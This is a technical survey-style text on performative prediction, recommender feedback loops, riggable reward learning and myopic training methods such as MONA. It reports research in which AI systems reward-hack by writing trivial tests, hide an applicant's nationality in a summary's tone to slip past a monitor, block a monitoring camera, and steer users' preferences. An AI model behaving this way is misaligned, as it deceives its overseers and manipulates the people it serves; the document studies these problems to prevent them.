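Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. To show this for strong convexity, Perdomo and colleagues use the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and an outcome y that always equals εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss on those data is lowest at θ = −1. The next outcomes are negative, so retraining then returns θ to +1, and it alternates forever however small ε is. Retraining can also fail if the outcome changes abruptly with θ. Suppose the outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, and the model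 predicts the outcome by θ. No value of θ is stable, and retraining jumps between 0 and 1.

The stable model and the optimum are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If people hardly respond to the model, influencing them can reduce the loss only slightly.

These counterexamples left open whether a better procedure could find a stable model when people respond strongly. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. If the required precision is high, this is true even when the ratio is only slightly above 1. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters.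 Developers can lower the ratio by adding a penalty on large parameters, which increases γ, but a heavy penalty may eliminate the useful stable models.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this result by requiring a weaker form of stability. They prove that a random choice among all the models used so far is approximately stable, however people respond, if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is a learner's total loss so far minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. Each round's data come from the model in use in that round, so the measured losses differ from the expected ones only by noise that averages out. This leaves only the average regret as a possible departure from stability. In the example with no stable value, retraining on all past data instead of the latest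 batch makes the model approach one half.

Farina and Perdomo think this explains why common methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. But the guarantee only compares the learner, in hindsight, with other models on the data that the learner's own models produced. They also note that in the worst case a stable solution has the highest performative risk of any available model.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, how often to release a model depends on how strongly people respond to it. Releasing it after every small update works well when they respond weakly. When they respond strongly, it is better to collect more data and refine the model before each release, which takes fewer releases but more data.

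### Learning and steering

A model can achieve a low performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate with an identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the replacement model's loss on today's data, and lowering it is learning in the usual sense. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the data shifting after the release, and reducing the total by lowering this term is steering.

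In the coin example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the first term from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because the optimal model fits the current data worse. The steering term of −0.0111 more than offsets this increase, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

If the designers wanted accurate probabilities, this is reward hacking, since the loss falls while the probabilities get worse. But steering is not reward hacking when the change in the data serves the intended objective, as it does when Lyft deliberately moves cars. The loss does not measure whether the change serves that objective.

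*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) discusses the systems that some American school districts use to predict which students will graduate. The schools help students with a low predicted chance, so the paper uses these systems as an example of influence that the institution intends. In a hypothetical case, a student has a 20% chance of graduating without help and 50% with it, and she gets help if her predicted chance is 40% or less. A prediction of 40% brings her help and has an expected squared loss of 0.26, while a prediction just above 40% denies her help and has a loss of about 0.20. The model with the lowest performative risk therefore rates her slightly too high for help, because a student who will probably drop out is easier to predict than one with an even chance. Its prediction is further from her actual chance of graduating than the other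 model's, and she is worse off.

In research on how people adapt to algorithms, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) makes a related distinction between gaming and improvement, based on whether a person changes something that causes the outcome. A student who switches schools to get a better class rank is gaming the admissions rule, while one who studies more becomes a better candidate. The same test partly helps with steering. A recommender that raises clicks by making its catalogue easier to search has improved something that users value. If it raises clicks by narrowing users' tastes, the clicks are just as real, but the test doesn't settle whether users are better off, so someone has to judge that.

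How much a company can gain by steering depends on its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the largest average change that a company can cause in its participants' data by any action from a given set. Under suitable conditions, the difference in performative risk between an ordinary trained model and the optimum is at most a constant times this power, so a company with no such power can gain only by learning. In a simple economic model, personalised predictions increase the power, and two companies offering perfect substitutes have none. For web search, the survey gives a rough estimate, based on a ranking experiment and assumed shares of traffic, that Google can influence around 30% of a competing site's visitors.

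### Why the data look right at a stable point

A company can check whether its model is stable by training new models on current data. If none does better on those data, the existing model is stable. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the company would have to compare it with every alternative, each on the data that the alternative would produce.

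In the coin example, the developer of the stable model has logs in which heads came up 75% of the time when X = 1, exactly as the model predicted. The optimal model has a loss of 0.1944 on those logs, so the developer would reject it in an offline comparison, even though its loss after release would be 0.1833. Collecting more logs under the stable model would not change this result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

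If the developer knows how sensitive people are to the released model (ε), the logs can still give some information about other models. The loss of an untried model θ after release differs from its loss on the logs by at most Lε‖θ − φ‖, where φ is the model that produced the logs. L is 1 here because changing a result from tails to heads changes the squared loss by at most 1. With ε = 0.2, the optimal model's loss after release is between about 0.178 and 0.211. The stable model's loss is 0.1875, so the optimal model might be better, but the developer has to release it to find out. These bounds can also rule out untried models that are bad enough on the logs and similar enough to one already tried.

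Stable models can also be harmful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of borrowers defaults 10% of the time at a normal interest rate and 20% of the time at a high one, and that a bank charges the high rate when the predicted risk is above 15%. A model that predicts 10% and a model that predicts 20% are both stable, because the logs collected under each match its predictions perfectly. If the bank starts with the second model, retraining on its own data will never lead it to the first. In this case, moving to the model with the lower performative risk would help the borrowers, which shows again that steering can be good or bad for the people it affects.

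### Populations that respond slowly or remember

People rarely respond to a new model all at once, and their response also depends on earlier models. A listener's taste in music, for example, reflects years of recommendations. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the population's current distribution d and the new model θ and returns the next distribution. A model and a distribution form a stable pair if deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and retraining on that distribution returns the same model. The sensitivity ε now limits how much the next distribution can change when either the model or the current distribution changes.

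Retraining converges to a stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. If β = γ, this requires ε below one half, whereas without memory any ε below 1 is enough. Brown and colleagues show with a simple example that the stricter condition is necessary. The outcome in each round is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the deployed model. The retrained model always predicts the last outcome, so each new model equals 1 plus 2ε times the previous model. With ε = 0.6 and a first model of 1, the sequence runs 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grows without limit. If the population had no memory and the outcome were 1 + 0.6θ, the sequence would settle at 2.5. Memory makes the loop unstable because the effects of earlier models persist and add to those of the current one.

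Because the population has memory, a short trial can also miss much of its response to a model. In another example from Brown and colleagues, the population moves a fraction δ of the remaining distance to its final response each round. If δ is 0.1 and a round lasts a day, a seven-day trial captures 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, of the eventual change. The trials at Meta and Yandex described earlier lasted a week. Nobody knows δ for those products, but a trial of that length could miss most of a slow change in taste. Brown and colleagues therefore judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss once the population has fully adjusted to it.

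They also simulated loan applications, starting from the records of 18,357 people. Three groups adjusted their finances to the bank's model, one immediately, one a round late and one two rounds late. Unless people responded very strongly to the model, its accuracy was high long before it stopped changing. Steady accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model and the people have stopped adjusting to each other. The slower groups also fared worse. At a medium strength of response, the group that reacted first received 2.37% more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the group that reacted last.

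The researchers are cautious about applying their theorem. A company chooses its loss function, but it has no clear way to verify that people respond according to a fixed rule, let alone measure how sensitive they are. The researchers recommend reading the results as conditional statements about what happens if the response is weak enough.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result to populations with memory, again without assuming anything about how the population responds. For a learner with low regret, no fixed model would have done better on average over the data that arose. But the data distributions need not settle. A recommender could satisfy this guarantee while its users' tastes moved further each month from where they started, so the guarantee does not prevent cumulative drift.

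### Performative reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions change the state it acts in next. When Lyft matches a driver with a rider, for example, the car moves. Standard theory accounts for this but assumes that the rules of the environment, meaning the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, stay fixed. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let these rules depend on the policy too, so both can change after a release. They give the example of self-driving cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

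Let V(π, π′) be the expected total reward of policy π in the environment that results from deploying π′. A policy π is stable if no other policy has a higher expected total reward in the environment that π produces. It is optimal if it maximizes V(π, π).

Mandal and colleagues show the difference in an environment with a single state and two actions, a and b. If the policy plays a with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − εθ for a and 0.5 + εθ for b. Action b has the higher reward whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy always plays b and gets 0.5 per step. With ε = 0.2, a policy with θ = 0.25 averages 0.525 per step, because sometimes playing a raises the reward for b. As with the coin, the stable policy's own data do not show this, since both actions have a reward of exactly 0.5 at θ = 0.

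To prove that retraining converges, they add a penalty of strength λ that keeps the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. With S states, a discount factor g, and sensitivities εᵣ for the rewards and εₚ for the transitions, the penalty has to satisfy

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − g)⁴.

For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.001, the bound on the penalty weight λ comes to about 197,000. If rewards are at most 1 per step, a penalty that large would far outweigh them, and the resulting policy would hardly be optimized for reward. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and convergence was easier in the experiments. These used a small grid on which a learner steered a shared figure towards a goal while other agents could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded gradually but failed to converge when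 they responded abruptly. In a second test with a fixed response, it converged only if λ was large enough.

Mandal (2024) later extended the theory in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, proving convergence to a stable policy for certain environments with infinitely many states. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) directly seeks the optimal policy. Whether that policy is desirable depends on the reward. If a recommender's reward is clicks and the users' tastes are part of the environment, the optimal policy takes full advantage of any change in taste that produces more clicks.

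Designers partly choose where to draw the line between the environment's state and its rules. If they include users' tastes in the state, a change in taste is an ordinary consequence of an action, and a system that plans far enough ahead gets credit for it. Whether a system learns to steer users' tastes then depends on which consequences its training rule credits to each action.

### Large neural networks

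The convergence theorem does not apply to large neural networks. Their loss is not convex in the parameters, and many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so there is no reason to expect a single stable model. Companies also retrain for a limited number of steps from the previous checkpoint rather than to the exact minimum. Users' responses can also change abruptly, because a small change in a score can swap two items in a ranking.

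Several researchers have relaxed the assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Mofakhami and colleagues in which the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so two networks with different weights but the same outputs produce the same data. The proof no longer needs convexity in the weights, but it still assumes that each round finds the best model for the current data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) also lets the data depend on predictions, and identifies cases in which also training on data from earlier rounds improves convergence. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025), another extension, still relies on a strongly convex loss in its proof.

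When losses are not convex, the goal has to be weaker. Anagnostides and colleagues define a first-order version of stability, in which no small change to the model would lower its loss on its own data by more than a set tolerance. Such a model may still be far from the best one, even on the current data. Farina and Perdomo's result does not require convexity in principle, but it requires a learner with provably low regret, and all their worked cases have convex losses.

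The definitions of performative risk, stability and optimality do not depend on convexity. Neither does the split into learning and steering, because it is an identity. The blind spot at a stable point also remains, because it comes from comparing models on data that only one of them produced. The ratio εβ/γ has no exact counterpart for a large network, but it is still a useful guide. A retraining loop is more likely to settle when people respond weakly to the model and it is clear from the data which model is best.

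Without the theorem, repeated updates may not converge, and a model that has stopped changing may not be close to the optimum. If a neural recommender's metrics level off, it may be near a stable point, but it may also be moving among several models that score equally well, or still be changing its users in ways the metrics do not measure.

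## When a learner gains by changing its own future data

A deployed model can change its users without learning to do so. Suppose a recommender shows some readers more crime novels, and a month later those readers click more often. Training reinforces the earlier recommendations only if the algorithm gives them credit for the later clicks. Whether a learner comes to exploit a feedback loop therefore depends on how far back in time the algorithm assigns credit.

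*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, calls this span the "incentivized episode". It is the period over which training penalises the model for ignoring an action's consequences. This can differ from what engineers call an episode. A company may log each chat as one episode but train on the rating of each reply separately. A reply then gets no credit for what the user does two messages later.

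In reinforcement learning, designers usually set how far ahead rewards count with a discount factor g between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by gᵏ. With g = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its value. With g = 0, the learner is myopic, meaning that each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. In principle, a myopic recommender gains nothing in training from changing its users' tastes, because the benefit comes later.

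### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that making a learner myopic is harder than this. They coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a learner causes in its own data. Their main example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Better predictions raise the score, but so does a change in the audience, for instance if hard-to-predict readers leave or the remaining readers develop more predictable tastes. They regard such changes as cheating when the designers wanted accurate predictions about the existing readers. They don't consider every shift harmful. A good collision warning system, for example, also changes its own data, because drivers avoid the crashes it predicts.

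In their terminology, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the learner actually adopts the behaviour. In supervised learning, for example, a model would score higher if it memorised the test answers, but developers keep this incentive hidden by leaving those answers out of the training data.

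A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is not capable enough, has trained too briefly or has easier ways to raise its score. A recommender that shows no sign of steering its users could therefore start steering them after an upgrade that only makes it more capable. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to find out which algorithms reveal incentives. Each is an environment so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

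### A game against the learner's past self

In the reinforcement-learning test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. It cooperates or defects in each round, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

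Whatever the learner did before, defecting adds 1/2 to its reward in the current round and subtracts 1 in the next. Constant defection therefore averages −1/2 per round, constant cooperation 0, and alternating −1/4. With a discount factor g, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next by 1, which is worth g now, so it increases the total discounted reward only if g is above 1/2. The test uses g = 0, so a truly myopic learner should always defect, and it passes if it does.

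Cooperation counts as failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve its future data, which the designers did not want it to do. A recommender would do the same if it gave up some clicks today to make its users easier to please next month.

Learners trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Population-based training is an outer loop, a process that selects among learners or versions by their results. Every learner still had a discount factor of 0, and its score was its reward in the last round of the interval. Even so, the learners often cooperated when populations were large and intervals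 were short.

The researchers suggest two explanations. First, an outer loop that scores a learner after several rounds measures the effect of its earlier actions on its later rewards. Second, an outer loop that acts after every round can still favour cooperation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too. Suppose there are five steady cooperators, each scoring 0, and one switches to defection. It scores 1/2 in that round, and the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. The copy also scores 1/2 once. After that, both defectors score −1/2 in every round, and the outer loop replaces them with copies of the cooperators.

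To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the interval. The learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round, as the explanation based on time predicts.

They also tried Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. The algorithm kept an average of the immediate rewards from each action and chose the action with the higher average, except that in each round it had a 10% chance of choosing at random. It failed in three of five runs, cooperating in about 80 to 90% of rounds. The learner would defect if each action were unrelated to the one before it, because the averages would then be 0 for defection and −1/2 for cooperation. But its actions come in streaks. In a streak of defections, every round after the first earns −1/2, which lowers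 the average for defection until it falls below the average for cooperation. In a streak of cooperation, most rounds earn 0. In the failed runs, the two averages stayed close together and the learner kept returning to cooperation.

These failures depended on an unusual starting point. The researchers gave each learner an artificial memory of one bad result from defecting, and began each run as if the learner had just cooperated. The learners always defected without this preparation, but with it 10 of the 30 runs in the full set failed, and the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is weak evidence that ordinary myopic learners often go wrong without an outer loop.

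### A forecast that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, the learner only makes predictions. At each step it predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each number is 0. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be 0 at the next step.

Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises the loss on that number to about 1.25 but cuts the loss on the first number to 0, so the total falls to about 1.25. As with the biased coin described earlier, an inaccurate forecast lowers the total loss by making the data easier to predict.

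Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. It adjusts the second prediction to reduce the current error, which is smallest when the prediction is 0, and does not account for the benefit at the next step. Learners often failed when population-based training selected them by their loss at the end of each interval. The loss function was the same in both cases, so a company cannot tell from its reward or loss function alone whether a system will steer its users. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm partly determines how a system achieves the ends its designers specify with a metric.

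### A simulated news recommender

The unit tests are far simpler than any product, so the researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current reader will click and uses that prediction to choose the top story. Seeing a topic in the top position always increases that type of reader's interest in it. Readers also become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top story interests them, which changes how often each type visits.

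In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 networks in separate copies of the simulation, both with and without population-based training, an outer loop that selected networks by accuracy every ten steps. With the outer loop, the networks became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up the whole audience.

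More accurate networks might change their readers more for other reasons, so Krueger and colleagues also compared how much networks of equal accuracy changed their readers. Below 60% accuracy, the networks with an outer loop changed readers less than the others did, and above 60% they changed them more. Apparently only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. If the same is true of real recommenders, a trial with a small or undertrained model could miss the problem.

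The simulation is evidence only of how much an outer loop adds, because the researchers built the shift into the readers' behaviour. They call the simulation an "extremely crude representation of reality". The pattern also depended on their settings, and held as long as the audience was evenly mixed at the start and the mix of readers changed faster than the readers' interests did.

### Context swapping

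Krueger and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, usually after every step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, the next learner to enter that copy receives the benefit. Since the outer loop compares learners with each other, giving up that reward helps another learner and lowers the first learner's rank.

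This reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners with one-round intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift caused by population-based training, and without an outer loop it mainly slowed learning. The copies diverged as their readers changed, so a swapped network had to serve a different audience from the one it had learned about. This seriously limits context swapping in real products, because the more strongly a recommender influences its users, the faster the groups served by different versions will diverge.

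### A/B tests and retraining as outer loops

Companies also run an outer loop when they A/B test models. A company gives two versions of a model to different groups of users and keeps the version with the better results. Each version influences the group that determines its score, so the company can select a myopic model because of its influence on users. Krueger and colleagues did not test this on a live product.

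In a hypothetical example, version A of a recommender gets clicks on 10% of its recommendations every day. Version B gets clicks on 9.9% on the first day, but it gradually narrows its users' tastes, which raises its rate by 0.05 percentage points a day. A one-day test favours A. Over seven days B does better, averaging 10.05%, even though its training never gave a recommendation credit for later clicks. B is slightly worse at choosing items for any given user, and its entire advantage comes from changing users' tastes.

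Selection in a company is usually much weaker than in these experiments, which used populations of up to 1,000 learners and sometimes selected after every step. A company may compare only a few versions a month, but it may do so for years, and small effects can add up if it builds each version from the previous winner. Longer tests do not solve the problem, because they capture more of a good version's lasting benefits but also more of its influence on users' tastes, and the click rate cannot separate the two.

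Retraining can also lengthen the period over which a choice gets credit for its effects, even if nobody compares versions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses recommenders that predict how long a user's session will last after each candidate video, then show the video with the highest prediction. YouTube's system worked this way in 2016. Each choice looks myopic because the system does not plan a sequence of videos, but the session's length also depends on later recommendations. If a video tends to draw viewers into a long series, its predicted session time is high, so the system shows it more often and then retrains on the resulting sessions.

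Carroll and colleagues prove that repeated deployment and retraining converges to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning if the predictions are accurate enough. In practice, prediction errors, changing users and extra ranking rules may weaken the effect. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest time span covered by any of a recommender's metrics as its real horizon. By that standard, a system that trains on monthly retention has a horizon of a month, even if it chooses each item greedily.

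### Learning and optimising a reward at the same time

In all these examples, the reward function stays fixed while the data change. A continual learner may also learn its reward function from the people it influences, for example when a company retrains its model of user approval on recent ratings. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and optimise it within "one life", with no earlier phase in which the designers settle the reward.

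Let R(h) be the reward function that such an agent has learned after a complete history h of actions and observations, averaged over any remaining uncertainty. The learning process is unriggable if the expected value

E[R(h) | π]

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. In other words, the agent's behaviour cannot push the result, on average, towards one reward function or another. A process without this property is riggable.

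The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker is easier and yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1. Suppose the child already knows its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". The child can then choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process riggable. An agent that maximises its final reward will ask the mother.

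If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career she recommends, the agent still asks her, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet both reward functions rank asking the father higher. The banker's gives 10 for asking the father and 9 for asking the mother, and the doctor's gives 1 and 0. The agent accepts a sure loss under either reward function so that the more generous one is applied to it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of sacrifice if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

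A riggable process can also make an agent avoid information. In a small grid simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asked neither kept an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions. The agent learned to take the banker's money without asking, for a nominal reward of 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, which its parents would have chosen, this was worth −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

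An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rewards. The chance that a white victory is rewarded is one-half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by reversing the rewards and losing on purpose. The researchers therefore define a stronger property, calling a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but cannot alter. The child's question has this property if the parents always agree.

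They also show how to make any process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope over the next hour can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Similarly, a recommender could optimise for what its users would have liked if they had never used it. A company cannot observe this, but it could try to estimate it from similar people without access to the system.

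Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Most products that learn from feedback meet this condition, because companies collect feedback so that users can change what the system does. The proofs assume an agent that can work out how its actions will affect its reward function, which a simple click predictor cannot do. A riggable process creates a present incentive in the sense used above, but whether a particular system pursues it depends on its algorithm, its abilities and any outer loop.

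### Users whose standards change

Carroll and colleagues model the user as being in some "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function for judging the system, and the system's actions can move the user from one state to another. In their model, this counts as influence if the user's reward function develops differently from how it would have without the system.

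In their main example, an AI system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, the first two cancel out, and influencing him is worthwhile if the interaction lasts at least three steps. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks has roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

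Ratings can also rise while users get something they consistently like less. In another example, a person initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence makes the person rate more generously, which raises the ratings to 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone both before and after the change. Over ten steps, however, leaving the person alone earns a total of 50, while influencing them at every step earns 0 + 9 × 20 = 180. A rise in average approval is therefore not enough to show that a system is serving its users better.

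One possible remedy is to learn the user's initial reward function and keep it fixed. This prevents the system from gaining by making the user's standards more generous, but the system can then resist the user's legitimate changes of mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences, the best policy under those preferences keeps him one, and even draws him back if he loses interest. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because a user kept in one state will keep expressing that state's preferences.

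Judging everything by the user's final preferences is worse. Under that standard, the system should expose Bob to conspiracy theories even when it takes only a single step, because he will approve afterwards. The child's choice of parent is a similar case, since it also involves only one action. A short horizon doesn't prevent the problem when an action creates the standard used to judge it.

The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every reward function the user could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. This objective would also rule out some useful products, because tutors and therapists are supposed to change people. The researchers doubt that any formula can determine which changes are legitimate,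 so designers still have to make that judgement.

### Shortening the horizon

Carroll and colleagues agree that shortening the horizon can help when long horizons make influence worthwhile. If the objective is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, a system that looks only one step ahead does not try to influence him. A learner cannot discover a strategy that takes ten steps if training covers only five, and a short horizon may end before the gains from influence make up for the initial loss of reward. They also prove a partial converse for a simple class of environments in which influence is irreversible. If the user's average reward is higher after influence than the best available without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss is fixed while the gain grows with every further step.

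But influence need not steadily increase or decrease as the horizon lengthens. In one of their constructed examples, the system commits at the start either to influencing the user or to leaving the user alone. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, 9 in the third, and 1 less in each step after that. Leaving the user alone earns 1 per step.

| Steps in the horizon | Total reward with influence | Total reward without influence |
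|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A company with a horizon of 10 steps could remove the incentive by shortening the horizon to less than 6 or lengthening it to more than 15.

Some kinds of influence increase reward immediately and reduce it only later. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust future recommendations, so a myopic recommender recommends it, while one with a longer horizon may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also reward building addictive habits, which take more time to establish, so no single horizon is safe for every product.

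### Myopic training with foresight from an overseer

Shortening the horizon also makes a learner worse at useful planning. With a discount factor of 0, for instance, Lyft's matching system would count only the fare and ignore where the driver ends up.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep some of this planning while training the agent myopically. At each step the agent maximises

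immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to give it without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can then learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps make sense to the overseer. The researchers prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but none to control later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them.

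They tested this on a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, even if they covered little of the task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, better tests. Training with the new method used the same rewards, but the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

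In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The myopically trained model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

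The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used that decision as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints changed the frozen copy's decisions. This is a serious obstacle for deployed learners because their feedback consists mostly of outcomes. If a company used next week's retention as its measure of approval, training would again reward a recommendation for its later effect on the user. Using Lyft's value estimates as approval would not restore the protection either, since the system learns them from what drivers go on to earn.

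The method also gives up strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In a small grid simulation, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when approval was less accurate, but when the horizon was too long, it learned to block the camera that monitored it. The researchers do not recommend the method for current systems. They consider the possible harm from these systems limited and advise more monitoring first.

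It also does not address reward hacking within a single step. An assistant can still earn approval by flattering a user in one reply, and one persuasive action can still mislead an overseer. Even without an incentive, a behaviour can occur by accident, and an outer loop such as A/B testing can still select for accidental influence.

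## Bandits: missing feedback, self-confirming choices and strategic suppliers

A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a simple model of a learner that has to choose while it learns. In each round the learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a random reward. The average reward depends on the arm, and the learner does not know it in advance. In a contextual bandit, such as Target's page layout system, the best arm can also depend on the user or situation.

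The learner receives a reward only for the arm it picked. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a patient who can receive only one of several treatments, so nobody observes how the others would have worked. Similarly, Rath and colleagues could not compare bandit algorithms on Target's old logs because the logs contain no clicks for layouts that the deployed system never showed.

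Researchers judge a bandit by its regret, which here means the reward it loses by not always picking the best arm:

regret after T rounds = Σ (μ* − μₜ),

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μₜ that of the arm picked in round t. A learner that always picks an arm 0.1 worse than the best has a regret of 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000. Regret that grows in proportion to T is called linear, and it means that the learner never stops making costly mistakes. The regret of good algorithms grows only as log T, so their average loss per round falls towards zero.

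A standard bandit has no state through which one choice could affect the next user. Each option's average reward stays fixed, and the next user comes from the same population regardless of what the last one saw. The learner therefore cannot gain by making users easier to please later, as a recommender that plans over many steps can. But its choices still determine what data it collects, and in real products they also affect which users return and how suppliers behave.

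### Self-confirming choices

Suppose item A has a true click rate of 0.6 and item B a rate of 0.5. A greedy rule shows each item once, then always shows the one with the higher average so far, choosing at random if they are tied.

| First view of A | First view of B | Probability | What the greedy rule does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| no click | click | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | never shows A again |
| click | no click | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | never shows B again |
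| no click | no click | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | keeps whichever item gets a click first |
| click | click | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | may switch between the items and can end up with either |

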